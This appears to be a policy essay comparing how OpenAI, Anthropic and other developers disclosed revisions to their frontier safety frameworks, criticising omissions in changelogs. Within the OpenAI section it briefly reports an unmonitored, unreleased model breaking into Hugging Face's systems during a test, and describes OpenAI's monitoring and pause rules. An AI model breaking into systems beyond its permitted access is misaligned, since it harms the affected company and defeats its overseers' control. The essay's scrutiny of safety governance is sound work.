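OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, just before it released its o3 model. Version 2 replaced the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and was close to a complete rewrite. OpenAI explained the revision at length and announced several cuts, but a former employee soon pointed out that its list of changes left one out. Comparing the two versions reveals several other cuts that are missing from the list.

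### What OpenAI published with version 2

OpenAI's blog post *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as "targeted improvements", with a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for safeguards.

A section of the framework gives four reasons for the update. OpenAI expected its models to become capable of severe harm soon, so it needed safeguards it could rely on. It was releasing models more often and wanted tests that could keep pace. More companies were building advanced models, so it thought it was important to share its latest thinking. It had also learned from a year of work on safety frameworks, both its own and other companies'. These reasons don't explain why any particular promise changed.

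For that, readers have to turn to Appendix A, a changelog with twelve numbered entries. OpenAI introduced them with the words "Key changes include", so it did not claim that the list was complete. Most of the entries describe additions or clarifications, but several disclose something that OpenAI was giving up:

- It dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels because they had played no part in its actual work.
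- It stopped tracking persuasion under the framework.
- It moved nuclear and radiological risks from the categories it tests for to a new group of Research Categories, which it only studies.
- It "deprioritized" safety drills, which the 2023 text had called for at least once a year, in favour of continuous testing of its safeguards.

OpenAI also called one of its old methods "flawed" in its changelog, so the document is more than advertising. The company had planned to judge safeguards by rerunning the same capability tests with the safeguards in place.

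Neither the post nor the framework includes a redline. The 2023 PDF is still online, so anyone can run a diff, but the rewrite is so extensive that a diff is of limited use. OpenAI did not say who approved the revision. The post and the new framework have the same date, and OpenAI gave no later effective date, so outsiders apparently had no chance to comment before version 2 took effect.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

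In 2023, persuasion was one of four risk categories that OpenAI tracked, along with cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. A model would reach the "critical" level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. OpenAI used a persuasive model as the first of two worked examples of how the framework would operate.

OpenAI gave three reasons in version 2 for removing persuasion from the framework. The company already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, and it investigated misuse. It thought many of the problems needed a society-wide response, such as laws on labelling AI-generated content. Persuasion also did not meet the framework's new criteria, which cover only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with older tools) and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI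 defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

OpenAI did not say which of the five criteria persuasion failed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concluded in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion could only have failed the last one. He thought the criterion had some merit, since society can often deal with a harm after it begins. But he argued that it suits persuasion badly, because people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the effect. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, thought OpenAI was right to remove persuasion. He was somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less so about the changes in people's opinions that OpenAI had focused on.

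They disagree about the decision, which both could assess because OpenAI had disclosed it properly. OpenAI named the change in the blog post, the changelog and the body of the framework, said where it would handle the risk instead, and gave reasons that critics could dispute.

### Tests of fine-tuned models

OpenAI handled another change, which concerned fine-tuning, very differently. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular use. It matters for safety testing because a model may have dangerous abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon could train the model on relevant material, and the resulting model may be considerably more capable in that field than the one OpenAI tested.

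In the 2023 framework, OpenAI said it wanted to test the "worst known case" by running its evaluations on base models and "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place. In version 2, it promised to test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best available supporting software. It would tailor the tests to the access it expected attackers to have, "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

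OpenAI usually does not release its model weights, so fine-tuning went from a general rule to something it would do in special cases. The closest changelog entry is number 6, where OpenAI wrote that it was providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach", meaning how it draws out a model's full ability, and would consider a range of techniques. The passage it describes is more detailed than before, but readers could not tell from the entry that OpenAI had narrowed a promise.

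Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out the omission on X, writing that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025). But he also wrote that he was "overall happy to see the Preparedness Framework updated", and that the update had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

The new rule has some justification. If people can reach a model only through OpenAI's own service, most of them can't retrain it however they like, so a test that assumes they can may overstate the danger. Version 2 also takes some account of fine-tuning by customers, because OpenAI lists "enabling finetuning" among the changes that can make its earlier assessment of a model out of date and bring the model back under the framework. The argument is weaker for theft, since a thief who has the weights can fine-tune them freely. OpenAI could have explained this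 reasoning in two sentences of the changelog, which would have let Adler and others dispute it.

### Other changes missing from the list

Mowshowitz warned readers, "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog. It is incomplete." He did not list what was missing, though he discussed some of it elsewhere in his review. The table lists five changes that OpenAI left out of the appendix, including the one Adler noticed.

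| | December 2023 | April 2025 | Closest entry in Appendix A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | Tests on versions fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning where it matches attackers' expected access, for example if OpenAI will release the weights | 6: "more detail" on elicitation |
| When OpenAI tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and at a chosen point in development if forecasts suggest a severe risk by then | 6: introduces automated tests, but not the new schedule |
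| Outside checks | Independent third parties "will" audit the evaluations and safeguards | Third parties test a model if OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and they are available | None |
| Unforeseen risks | A continuous search for "unknown unknowns" | Periodic reviews of the risk categories | 3 and 5: new criteria and Research Categories |
| Amending the framework | A written case with the evidence for and against each change | The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposals and makes a recommendation | 12: "Clarify the governance process" |

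("Effective compute" is a measure of the resources behind a model that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.)

The loss of the outside audits is probably the most important of these for the public. In 2023, OpenAI promised that audits would happen, with the loophole that it decided how often. In version 2, OpenAI decides whether to have outside testing at all.

Mowshowitz objected most to the treatment of unforeseen risks. He argued that OpenAI would now deal with unknown dangers by revising the framework once they became known, which defeats the purpose of having a category for them. The change is smaller than he suggests, because in 2023 OpenAI also planned to add categories as it discovered new risks. But at that time it required its Preparedness team to keep looking for such risks and argue for their inclusion.

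The last row is a minor change, but it affects later revisions. The 2023 rule required anyone proposing a change to write down the evidence against it. The board would have seen these internal documents, though the public would not, and they would have been a good starting point for a published rationale.

OpenAI also left out changes to the thresholds themselves, some of which were raised and others lowered. In the 2023 version, a model counted as critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. In version 2, the model has to be a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or speed up OpenAI's progress fivefold for several months. This threshold is much higher, as Mowshowitz complained. OpenAI explained in the text why it had separated self-improvement from other kinds of autonomy, but not why it had raised the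 threshold.

OpenAI seems to have lowered the threshold for the critical level in cybersecurity, which makes the framework stricter. In 2023, one of the two ways to reach that level was for a model to develop working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In version 2, "many hardened real-world critical systems" are enough. Mowshowitz considered the cybersecurity thresholds essentially unchanged, but the new wording mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI designated its Astra model as critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have argued that this did not amount to "all software projects", though Astra might still have qualified the other way, by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on its own.

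OpenAI's list omitted the stricter cybersecurity threshold, which a company trying only to hide bad news would have advertised. This suggests that at least some of the omissions came from haste or a loose idea of what a changelog is for, though they leave readers equally uninformed whatever the reason.

### A more favourable reading

Stein-Perlman called version 2 "clearly better" than its predecessor but "totally inadequate", especially on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. His review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits the company with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. He considered OpenAI's old method of judging safeguards badly confused. A model that usually refuses dangerous requests will pass a capability test if testers simply ask it the questions, but a determined user can still get around the refusals.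 Version 2 no longer relies on that method. It also covers the danger that a misaligned model causes harm while OpenAI's own staff are using it, which the 2023 version addressed in a single sentence.

Stein-Perlman noticed several of the deletions but minded them less than Adler and Mowshowitz did, because he believed OpenAI had never kept the deleted promises. He wrote that OpenAI had "ignored" its commitments to test fine-tuned models and arrange independent audits, and that the category for unknown unknowns "never made sense" and had gone unused. He therefore called the new passage on outside testing "weaker but more honest".

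This is a reasonable defence of the new text, and close to Owen Cotton-Barratt's argument about Anthropic's security footnote. If OpenAI wasn't going to arrange audits, it was better not to promise them in the framework.

But it is no defence of the changelog. If Stein-Perlman is right, OpenAI should have disclosed both that it was withdrawing each of these promises and that it had not kept them. Appendix A contains neither disclosure. Anthropic had set a better example six months earlier by disclosing its own shortfalls when it published its new policy. Readers who compare the two versions of OpenAI's framework can see that the audit promise is gone, but not whether any audit took place.

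OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to any of the three critics about the omissions, so it is hard to know whether the company regarded fine-tuning as covered by entry 6, thought the change too small to list, or overlooked it.

### The clause about rivals

Version 2 also introduced a rule for relaxing OpenAI's requirements. If a rival releases a model that can help novices make biological weapons and does little to prevent misuse, anyone who wants that help can get it from the rival. Strict safeguards on OpenAI's model would then prevent less harm. The remaining risk is the marginal risk, the danger that OpenAI's model adds to what is already available.

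In that situation, OpenAI says that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for the capability concerned. It first has to confirm rigorously that the rival's model is as dangerous as it seems and lacks comparable safeguards. It must then meet these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
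- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI disclosed the clause in its blog post and in entry 11 of the changelog, but both summaries make it sound slightly more benign than it is. They refer to a rival that "releases" a dangerous system, while the clause also applies if a rival only develops one. The post also omits the promise to share supporting information. Entry 11 begins with "Clarify our focus on marginal risk", but the clause is a new permission, not a clarification, because the 2023 framework has no provision for matching OpenAI's safeguards to anyone else's.

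Stein-Perlman still approved of the clause. He did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but he thought a promise to be open about an adjustment was better than nothing and might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards had become inadequate. Mowshowitz also welcomed the promise of a public acknowledgement, but he wanted OpenAI to have to name the rival and explain exactly which commitment it was setting aside. He warned that two companies might each declare the other reckless and relax their rules in turn, and suggested that a trusted third party decide which was more protective.

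The promise has no deadline, so OpenAI could acknowledge an adjustment after the less protected model is already in use. OpenAI may also be able to take rivals into account without formally making an adjustment. Under a separate passage in version 2, the Safety Advisory Group is to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", including those of other companies, when assessing whether safeguards are sufficient. If the group judges a safeguard sufficient partly because a rival's model is already available, it isn't clear that OpenAI would have to announce anything.

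There is no public sign that OpenAI had used the clause by December 2026. Its announcements about Astra that August describe tighter safeguards, whereas the clause permits looser ones. However, outsiders could not distinguish an unacknowledged adjustment from no adjustment, so they depend on OpenAI to keep its promise to acknowledge any it makes.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, OpenAI had not yet worked out what safeguards would be enough for models at the critical level. It wrote that it would "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified them, and that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

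In May 2026, when OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework, it still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to the night before. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls.

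Eleven days later the company told reporters that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) said the reason was that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in the framework, which mostly dated from 2023. There had also been an accident during a test, in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

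OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), is milder about the framework. The company said it "will evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and that it needed an approach that "extends beyond" the current version. It intended to involve outside organisations, but did not give a date or publish a draft.

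This was better disclosure than in April 2025, when OpenAI announced the changes and published the new text at the same time. Outsiders now knew that a revision was coming and roughly why, and they could send OpenAI their views before it was final. But they had no draft text to comment on. They could ask OpenAI to restore the audit promise, for example, but could not tell whether the company had already decided.

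OpenAI was much more specific about what it had already changed in practice. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and of all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as its Sol model used tools. If monitoring detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much inference compute (the computing power used to run models) as the activity being monitored. None of these rules are in version 2 of the framework, which was, unusually, less strict than the developer's actual practice.

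On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had said only that it expected to update its framework before reaching this point. The post still links to the April 2025 version, so that update had not appeared.

The rule about halting development is harder to assess. In August, OpenAI let some training and evaluation work on Astra continue where it met the new security requirements. If those requirements amount to the critical standard that version 2 called for, OpenAI may have complied, because the rule does not require it to put the standard in the framework or publish it before work resumes. Version 2 describes safeguards only for the level below critical, so an outsider checking compliance would have to piece the standard together from blog posts and then decide whether it was complete on the day the rule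 first applied.

OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, set out early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices", but didn't say whether this was the new Preparedness Framework or another document. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described OpenAI's safeguards from research through to public release. OpenAI had said in August that the revised framework would cover much the same ground.

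OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework as of early December 2026, so there is no new changelog to judge yet. Version 2 remains the official text, but to find OpenAI's current rules, readers have to compare it with at least five later posts and work out which parts those posts replace.

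## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and the four updates that followed

Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with an almost entirely new document, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, and revised it four times by July. It explained the rewrite at length but published no redline. It published a redline and a short list of changes with each later version, but gave reasons for only some of the changes.

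### What happened to the promise to pause

Before version 3.0, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable, so it would have had to pause if it could not build those safeguards in time. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, which depend on how advanced and how careful its competitors are.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes two such situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which that version defined as models that could fit two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic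 has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make the same argument, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless competitor.

The old promise was also less firm than many readers thought. GovAI points to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. In the 2023 policy this exception covered only an "extreme emergency". Anthropic broadened it in version 2.0, but the long changelog for that version doesn't mention the change. GovAI sees the rewrite partly as a change of starting point, from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors were careless to weaker ones that it will raise if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. But GovAI also criticises Anthropic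 for never correcting people who thought the old promise was binding.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and added two kinds of document. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them. It will also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it does not regard as hard commitments.

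### The reasons Anthropic gave

In the policy's introduction, Anthropic argues that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do. It says that if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, those others would set the pace of AI development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

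Anthropic gave different reasons in the announcement: its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. Its example of ambiguity was biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Laboratory studies would be better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. Its example of the strictest requirements was a security standard from the research organisation RAND for stopping the most capable state hackers, which RAND describes as "currently not possible".

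These points explain why the old commitments were hard to meet, but not why Anthropic had to withdraw the promise to pause. A company that cannot build the required safeguards can still keep such a promise by pausing. To justify withdrawing it, Anthropic needs the argument that pausing unilaterally would make the world less safe. That argument is the central claim and the one most open to dispute, but Anthropic left it out of the announcement.

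Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained it in more detail in his own blog post. According to GovAI, he emphasised how much work the ASL-3 protections had taken and wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". GovAI also says the old policy gave Anthropic a motive to decide that a model hadn't passed a threshold when passing it would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can report a high risk and carry on, so its reports might become more honest. GovAI doubts that such a report would have the same public effect as a pause, which would have been a credible warning because it was costly.

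GovAI found the collective action argument largely convincing, but thought that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

### How plainly Anthropic described the loss

GovAI wrote in its summary that Anthropic had "dropped its pause commitment". Anthropic officials gave interviews to TIME, which reported that the company was dropping the central pledge of its safety policy.

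Anthropic's announcement never uses the word "pause". It describes the main change under the heading "Separating our plans as a company from our recommendations for the industry", and says the company wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". Someone who knew the old policy could work out that Anthropic had dropped a promise, but a newcomer could finish the announcement thinking that the company had mainly reorganised the policy and added some reports. The two-sentence changelog entry would not have helped, because it only links to the announcement.

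Anthropic was clearer in the policy itself. The company wrote on page three that the previous RSP had committed it to reducing risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did, and that it could not follow its new industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. This fairly describes what Anthropic gave up, but readers still have to infer that the old commitment could have required a pause.

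Karnofsky was more direct than anyone else at the company. In a passage GovAI quotes, he called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3". "Implied" is debatable, because Version 2.2 opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and a promise not to train is hard to distinguish from a promise to stop training. The exception for careless competitors is better support for his view that the commitment was limited. Either way, the announcement should have said, as he did, that this was the biggest change.

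Critics also complained that Anthropic had left out political pressure. When it published version 3.0, the company was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over its limits on military use of Claude. In the announcement, Anthropic blames only a general "anti-regulatory political climate" and does not mention the dispute. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, since the RSP deals with catastrophic risks and Anthropic covers permitted uses in a separate policy. At least part of the package was also ready by 19 February, the date on one of the Roadmap's first goals. Still, anyone following the news that week would have wondered whether the dispute played a role, and Anthropic could have addressed this in a sentence.

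In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". He also paid less attention than usual to the exact wording of version 3.0, because he thought Anthropic had designed it for flexibility. If he is right about the design, readers will learn less about how Anthropic will behave from a redline of future versions.

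GovAI also reacted rather negatively at first, but became more favourable on closer study. It had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and preferred an honest statement of constraints to a commitment that the company wouldn't follow in practice. It still worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

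### What would work better than a redline

A redline of version 3.0 would have had the same weakness as one of version 2.0, and it would also have made promises that Anthropic retained look withdrawn. Anthropic reworded and moved the ASL-3 protections, so they would have looked as if they had been deleted along with the commitment to pause.

A better way to disclose a rewrite is with a table that lists every commitment in the old version and what became of it. The table below is a partial example, based on GovAI's analysis and the texts themselves.

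| Commitment or threshold in version 2.2 | What became of it in version 3.0 | Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| No training or deployment of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Replaced by promises to delay in two situations that depend on competitors | Describes the change in general terms |
| ASL-3 protections | Kept | Counts them among the policy's successes |
| ASL-4 security for more capable models | Moved to the recommendations for the whole industry | Describes the change in general terms |
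| A written case about misalignment risks once a model passes the AI R&D-4 threshold | Dropped with the threshold, though Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground | No mention |
| Thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons | Removed | No mention |
| New text public before a change takes effect | New text public on or before the effective date | No mention |

The fourth row shows why the omissions matter. On 10 February, Anthropic wrote that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not passed the AI R&D-4 threshold, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it removed the threshold. The public may not have lost much, because Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though the threshold did not yet require one. But a company that removes a threshold just as its models approach it should say so prominently.

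The fifth row is probably less important for safety, since Anthropic may have concluded that these weapons were unlikely to lead to catastrophe. This explanation is GovAI's guess, because the new policy contains none.

A developer could still describe a change misleadingly in such a table, but omitting one would be harder because the table should have an entry for every promise in the previous version, and anyone can check it against that version. Making the table takes little work for a document of around twenty pages, since the developer presumably knows what it removed.

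Anthropic already does something similar for its Roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or meaningfully modified, with the original wording and the date it set each one, so readers can find out what happened to a goal without comparing two documents. For example, in February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The target date was 1 January 2027. The archive records that Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October 2026 and removed it from the Roadmap on 19 October.

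### Version 3.1 and the questions from readers

Anthropic published version 3.1 on 2 April 2026, 37 days after the rewrite. It said on its website that readers had noticed two unclear passages, and that clarifying them did not significantly change the substance.

The first passage defined a highly capable model. In version 3.0, this was one that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the first meaning.

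Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) illustrates the point with numbers. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two such years of progress in one would give 9 × 9 = 81 times. If AI made researchers twice as productive, and this doubled progress on algorithms but left growth in computing power unchanged, the improvement would be only 3 × 9 = 27 times. A model could therefore double researchers' productivity without reaching the threshold.

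Anthropic picked the reading that is harder for a model to meet of the two, but didn't say so in either of its summaries. The threshold determines when the remaining promises to delay apply. However, Anthropic went beyond clarifying a phrase by adding a second way to reach the threshold, which its models would meet if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. In the changelog, Anthropic admitted to "some substantive changes" to the threshold, but on its website it called the same revision minor.

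The other passage concerned pausing. Some readers had apparently wondered whether Anthropic would pause only in the situations listed in the appendix. Anthropic added that the appendix's commitments do not prevent it from taking precautions in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The addition created no new obligation, since Anthropic was always free to do this, but it explicitly mentioned the possibility of a pause, which the February announcement had not done.

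Readers therefore influenced the text, and Anthropic gave them credit for it. They got clearer language but not the old commitment.

The website listed two clarifications, but the changelog has a third item, about how Anthropic uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. Under version 3.0, "separate internal reviewers" would provide that feedback, while under version 3.1 Anthropic only promises to "solicit" it. The changelog lists the topic but omits that the reviewers no longer have to be separate.

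Anthropic also changed which unreleased models a Risk Report must cover, and neither summary lists this change. Version 3.0 required coverage of an internal model if it posed significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Version 3.1 instead compares the internal model with any model in an earlier Risk Report. Suppose Anthropic reports on a powerful internal model in February and builds another in May that is just as risky. Version 3.0 would require coverage of the May model if it was significantly riskier than anything public, but version 3.1 would not. The new test could be stricter in other cases, such as when the riskiest public model had not yet appeared in a report.

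Anthropic had a redline of version 3.1 on its website by 29 April, so readers could find both of these changes. Few would have looked for such small changes, but the company had just written that it would log all changes both on the page and in the changelog.

### Versions 3.2 and 3.3

Version 3.2, from 29 April, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers, whereas before it only had to consult the Trust. Anthropic also promised to brief the Trust regularly. The summary is clear and complete enough, but it gives no reason for any of the three changes. A company has less to justify when it accepts more oversight, but it would still be useful to know whether the Trust had asked for these powers.

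Anthropic's explanation of version 3.3, from 26 May, is less satisfactory. The company wrote that it had revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". That wording is too vague for readers to tell whether the threshold went up or down.

The change seems to have both widened and narrowed the threshold. Under the earlier wording, a model had to significantly help people make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which presumably dates from version 3.3, also includes weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. A model that was merely very helpful to such a team might have met the old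 threshold but not the new one. Anthropic could have explained this in two sentences in the changelog.

Anthropic also narrowed its reporting on unreleased models between versions 3.1 and 3.4. The reporting in version 3.1 covered significant risks from any of the policy's thresholds, including biological weapons, while in version 3.4 it covers only risks from misaligned models and automated research. A plausible reason is that outsiders can't ask an unreleased model for help with a weapon unless they steal it. Anthropic doesn't mention the narrower scope in any changelog entry, although it says in the 3.3 entry that it "refines" its approach to a related type of report.

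### A loosening that Anthropic listed openly

Anthropic handled a change in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, much better. Since February it had promised to share each unredacted Risk Report with all of its "regular-clearance" staff. In version 3.4 it promises to share the full text with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with the rest of the regular-clearance staff.

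This loosens an internal check. Anthropic has to get an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can decide that the public version omits such information. According to the policy, employees who have read the full report can raise concerns if they disagree with the redactions. With fewer readers, fewer people could do so. The figure of 200 is also fixed, so it would fall from a tenth of the staff to a twentieth if the staff grew from 2,000 to 4,000. The policy doesn't explain how Anthropic chooses the 200.

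Readers can make these objections because of how Anthropic disclosed the change. In the changelog, Anthropic states the old rule and the new one in the same sentence, so nobody needs to find version 3.3 to see what changed. Anthropic explains that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate throughout a growing company, and specifies what other staff will still receive. The redline confirms the wording. This is a much more honest way to announce bad news than OpenAI's description of its narrower fine-tuning tests as "more detail".

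The disclosure still had gaps. Anthropic's website lists the change but not the reason, which readers have to find on the last page of the PDF. Anthropic does not say in the entry who approved the change. It dated the website summary 8 July, the day the version took effect, so there is no sign that outsiders had a chance to comment beforehand.

The same update contained four other changes:

- Anthropic raised the bar for its automated research threshold, as described below.
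- A Risk Report now describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to analyse very recent developments in a hurry.
- Anthropic must indicate where it has redacted a public report, which it said it had already done in the previous one.
- Different outside reviewers may examine different parts of a report, provided that at least one of them sees each part.

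On its website, Anthropic summarized the first item only by saying that the revised threshold would "better track the threat model of concern", a phrase it had also used in May and one that readers would have had trouble understanding. It gave a fuller explanation in the changelog. Anthropic had faced questions about whether the threshold would be passed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other obstacles slowed it down by about the same amount, and decided that it would not. To pass the threshold, progress now has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace the company saw before AI made significant contributions, and also twice as fast as it would expect without AI.

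Anthropic argued that steady progress gives no particular reason to expect a runaway acceleration, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". This is a serious reason that would have been worth repeating on the website, because the question was becoming urgent. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

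Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, has a section of about three pages on changes to the RSP since the previous report, including the spring and summer revisions. It groups them by subject, with headings for the two revised thresholds, coverage dates, redactions and governance. For someone who checks the policy twice a year, this is more convenient than four separate changelog entries.

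### All nine versions compared

The table covers every version of the RSP up to early December 2026. "Website" refers to the summary on Anthropic's policy page.

| Version | Effective date | Redline | Summary of changes | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Not applicable | First version | Not applicable |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | No | Eleven changelog paragraphs, without the dropped ASL-4 promise | For many of the changes |
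| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | No | Changelog discloses the end of the ASL-4 promise; website does not | For ending the promise |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Yes | Changelog and website | For the change, but not its timing |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No | Two sentences in the changelog; short note on the website | Long announcement and policy introduction |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Yes | Three points in the changelog; two on the website | Readers' questions |
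| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Yes | Same three changes in both | None |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Yes | Same three changes in both | One vague phrase about the weapons threshold |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Yes | Same five changes in both | For three changes, with more detail in the changelog |

Anthropic now provides redlines more consistently, but only for the revisions that were easiest to follow without them. It provided none for versions 2.0 and 3.0, which changed the most, so readers have to rely on the company's own account of those changes.

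### The website update of 2 December 2026

Anthropic's policy page is now dated 2 December 2026, but Anthropic still lists version 3.4 of the RSP as current. In a copy of the page from November, the subtitle was "Anticipating and securing against emerging threats that accompany increasingly powerful models". The new subtitle begins "A voluntary framework". The policy already contained that description, so the edit changes the emphasis but not the rules.

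The update came two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company was pausing the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic appears to have been using the freedom it described in version 3.1, not following a rule in the RSP. It can presumably end the pause in the same way, without revising the policy or adding to the changelog.

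## How Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI present their revisions

Google DeepMind keeps every old version of its safety framework online and added a changelog in 2026. Meta explained its one large revision in a blog post but left out the change most obvious to readers of the old text. xAI does not appear to have explained any of its revisions. None of the three companies seems to have published a redline.

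The table lists the known versions up to early December 2026.

| Developer | Version | Date | Explanation published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Announcement |
| | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Announcement and footnotes |
| | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Announcement |
| | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Changelog and a note added to the previous announcement |
| Meta | 1.1, Frontier AI Framework | 3 February 2025 | First text, despite its number |
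| | 2, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 8 April 2026 | Announcement |
| xAI | Draft | 10 February 2025 | None found |
| | Draft, second copy | 20 February 2025 | None found |
| | Risk Management Framework | 20 August 2025 | None found |
| | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 | None found |
| | The same, revised | 30 June 2026 | None found |

### What Google DeepMind explained

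Google DeepMind lists all four versions on its website, and since version 2.0 the framework has also linked to the earlier texts, so anyone can compare them. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced the first version in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* and wrote that they expected it to "evolve significantly".

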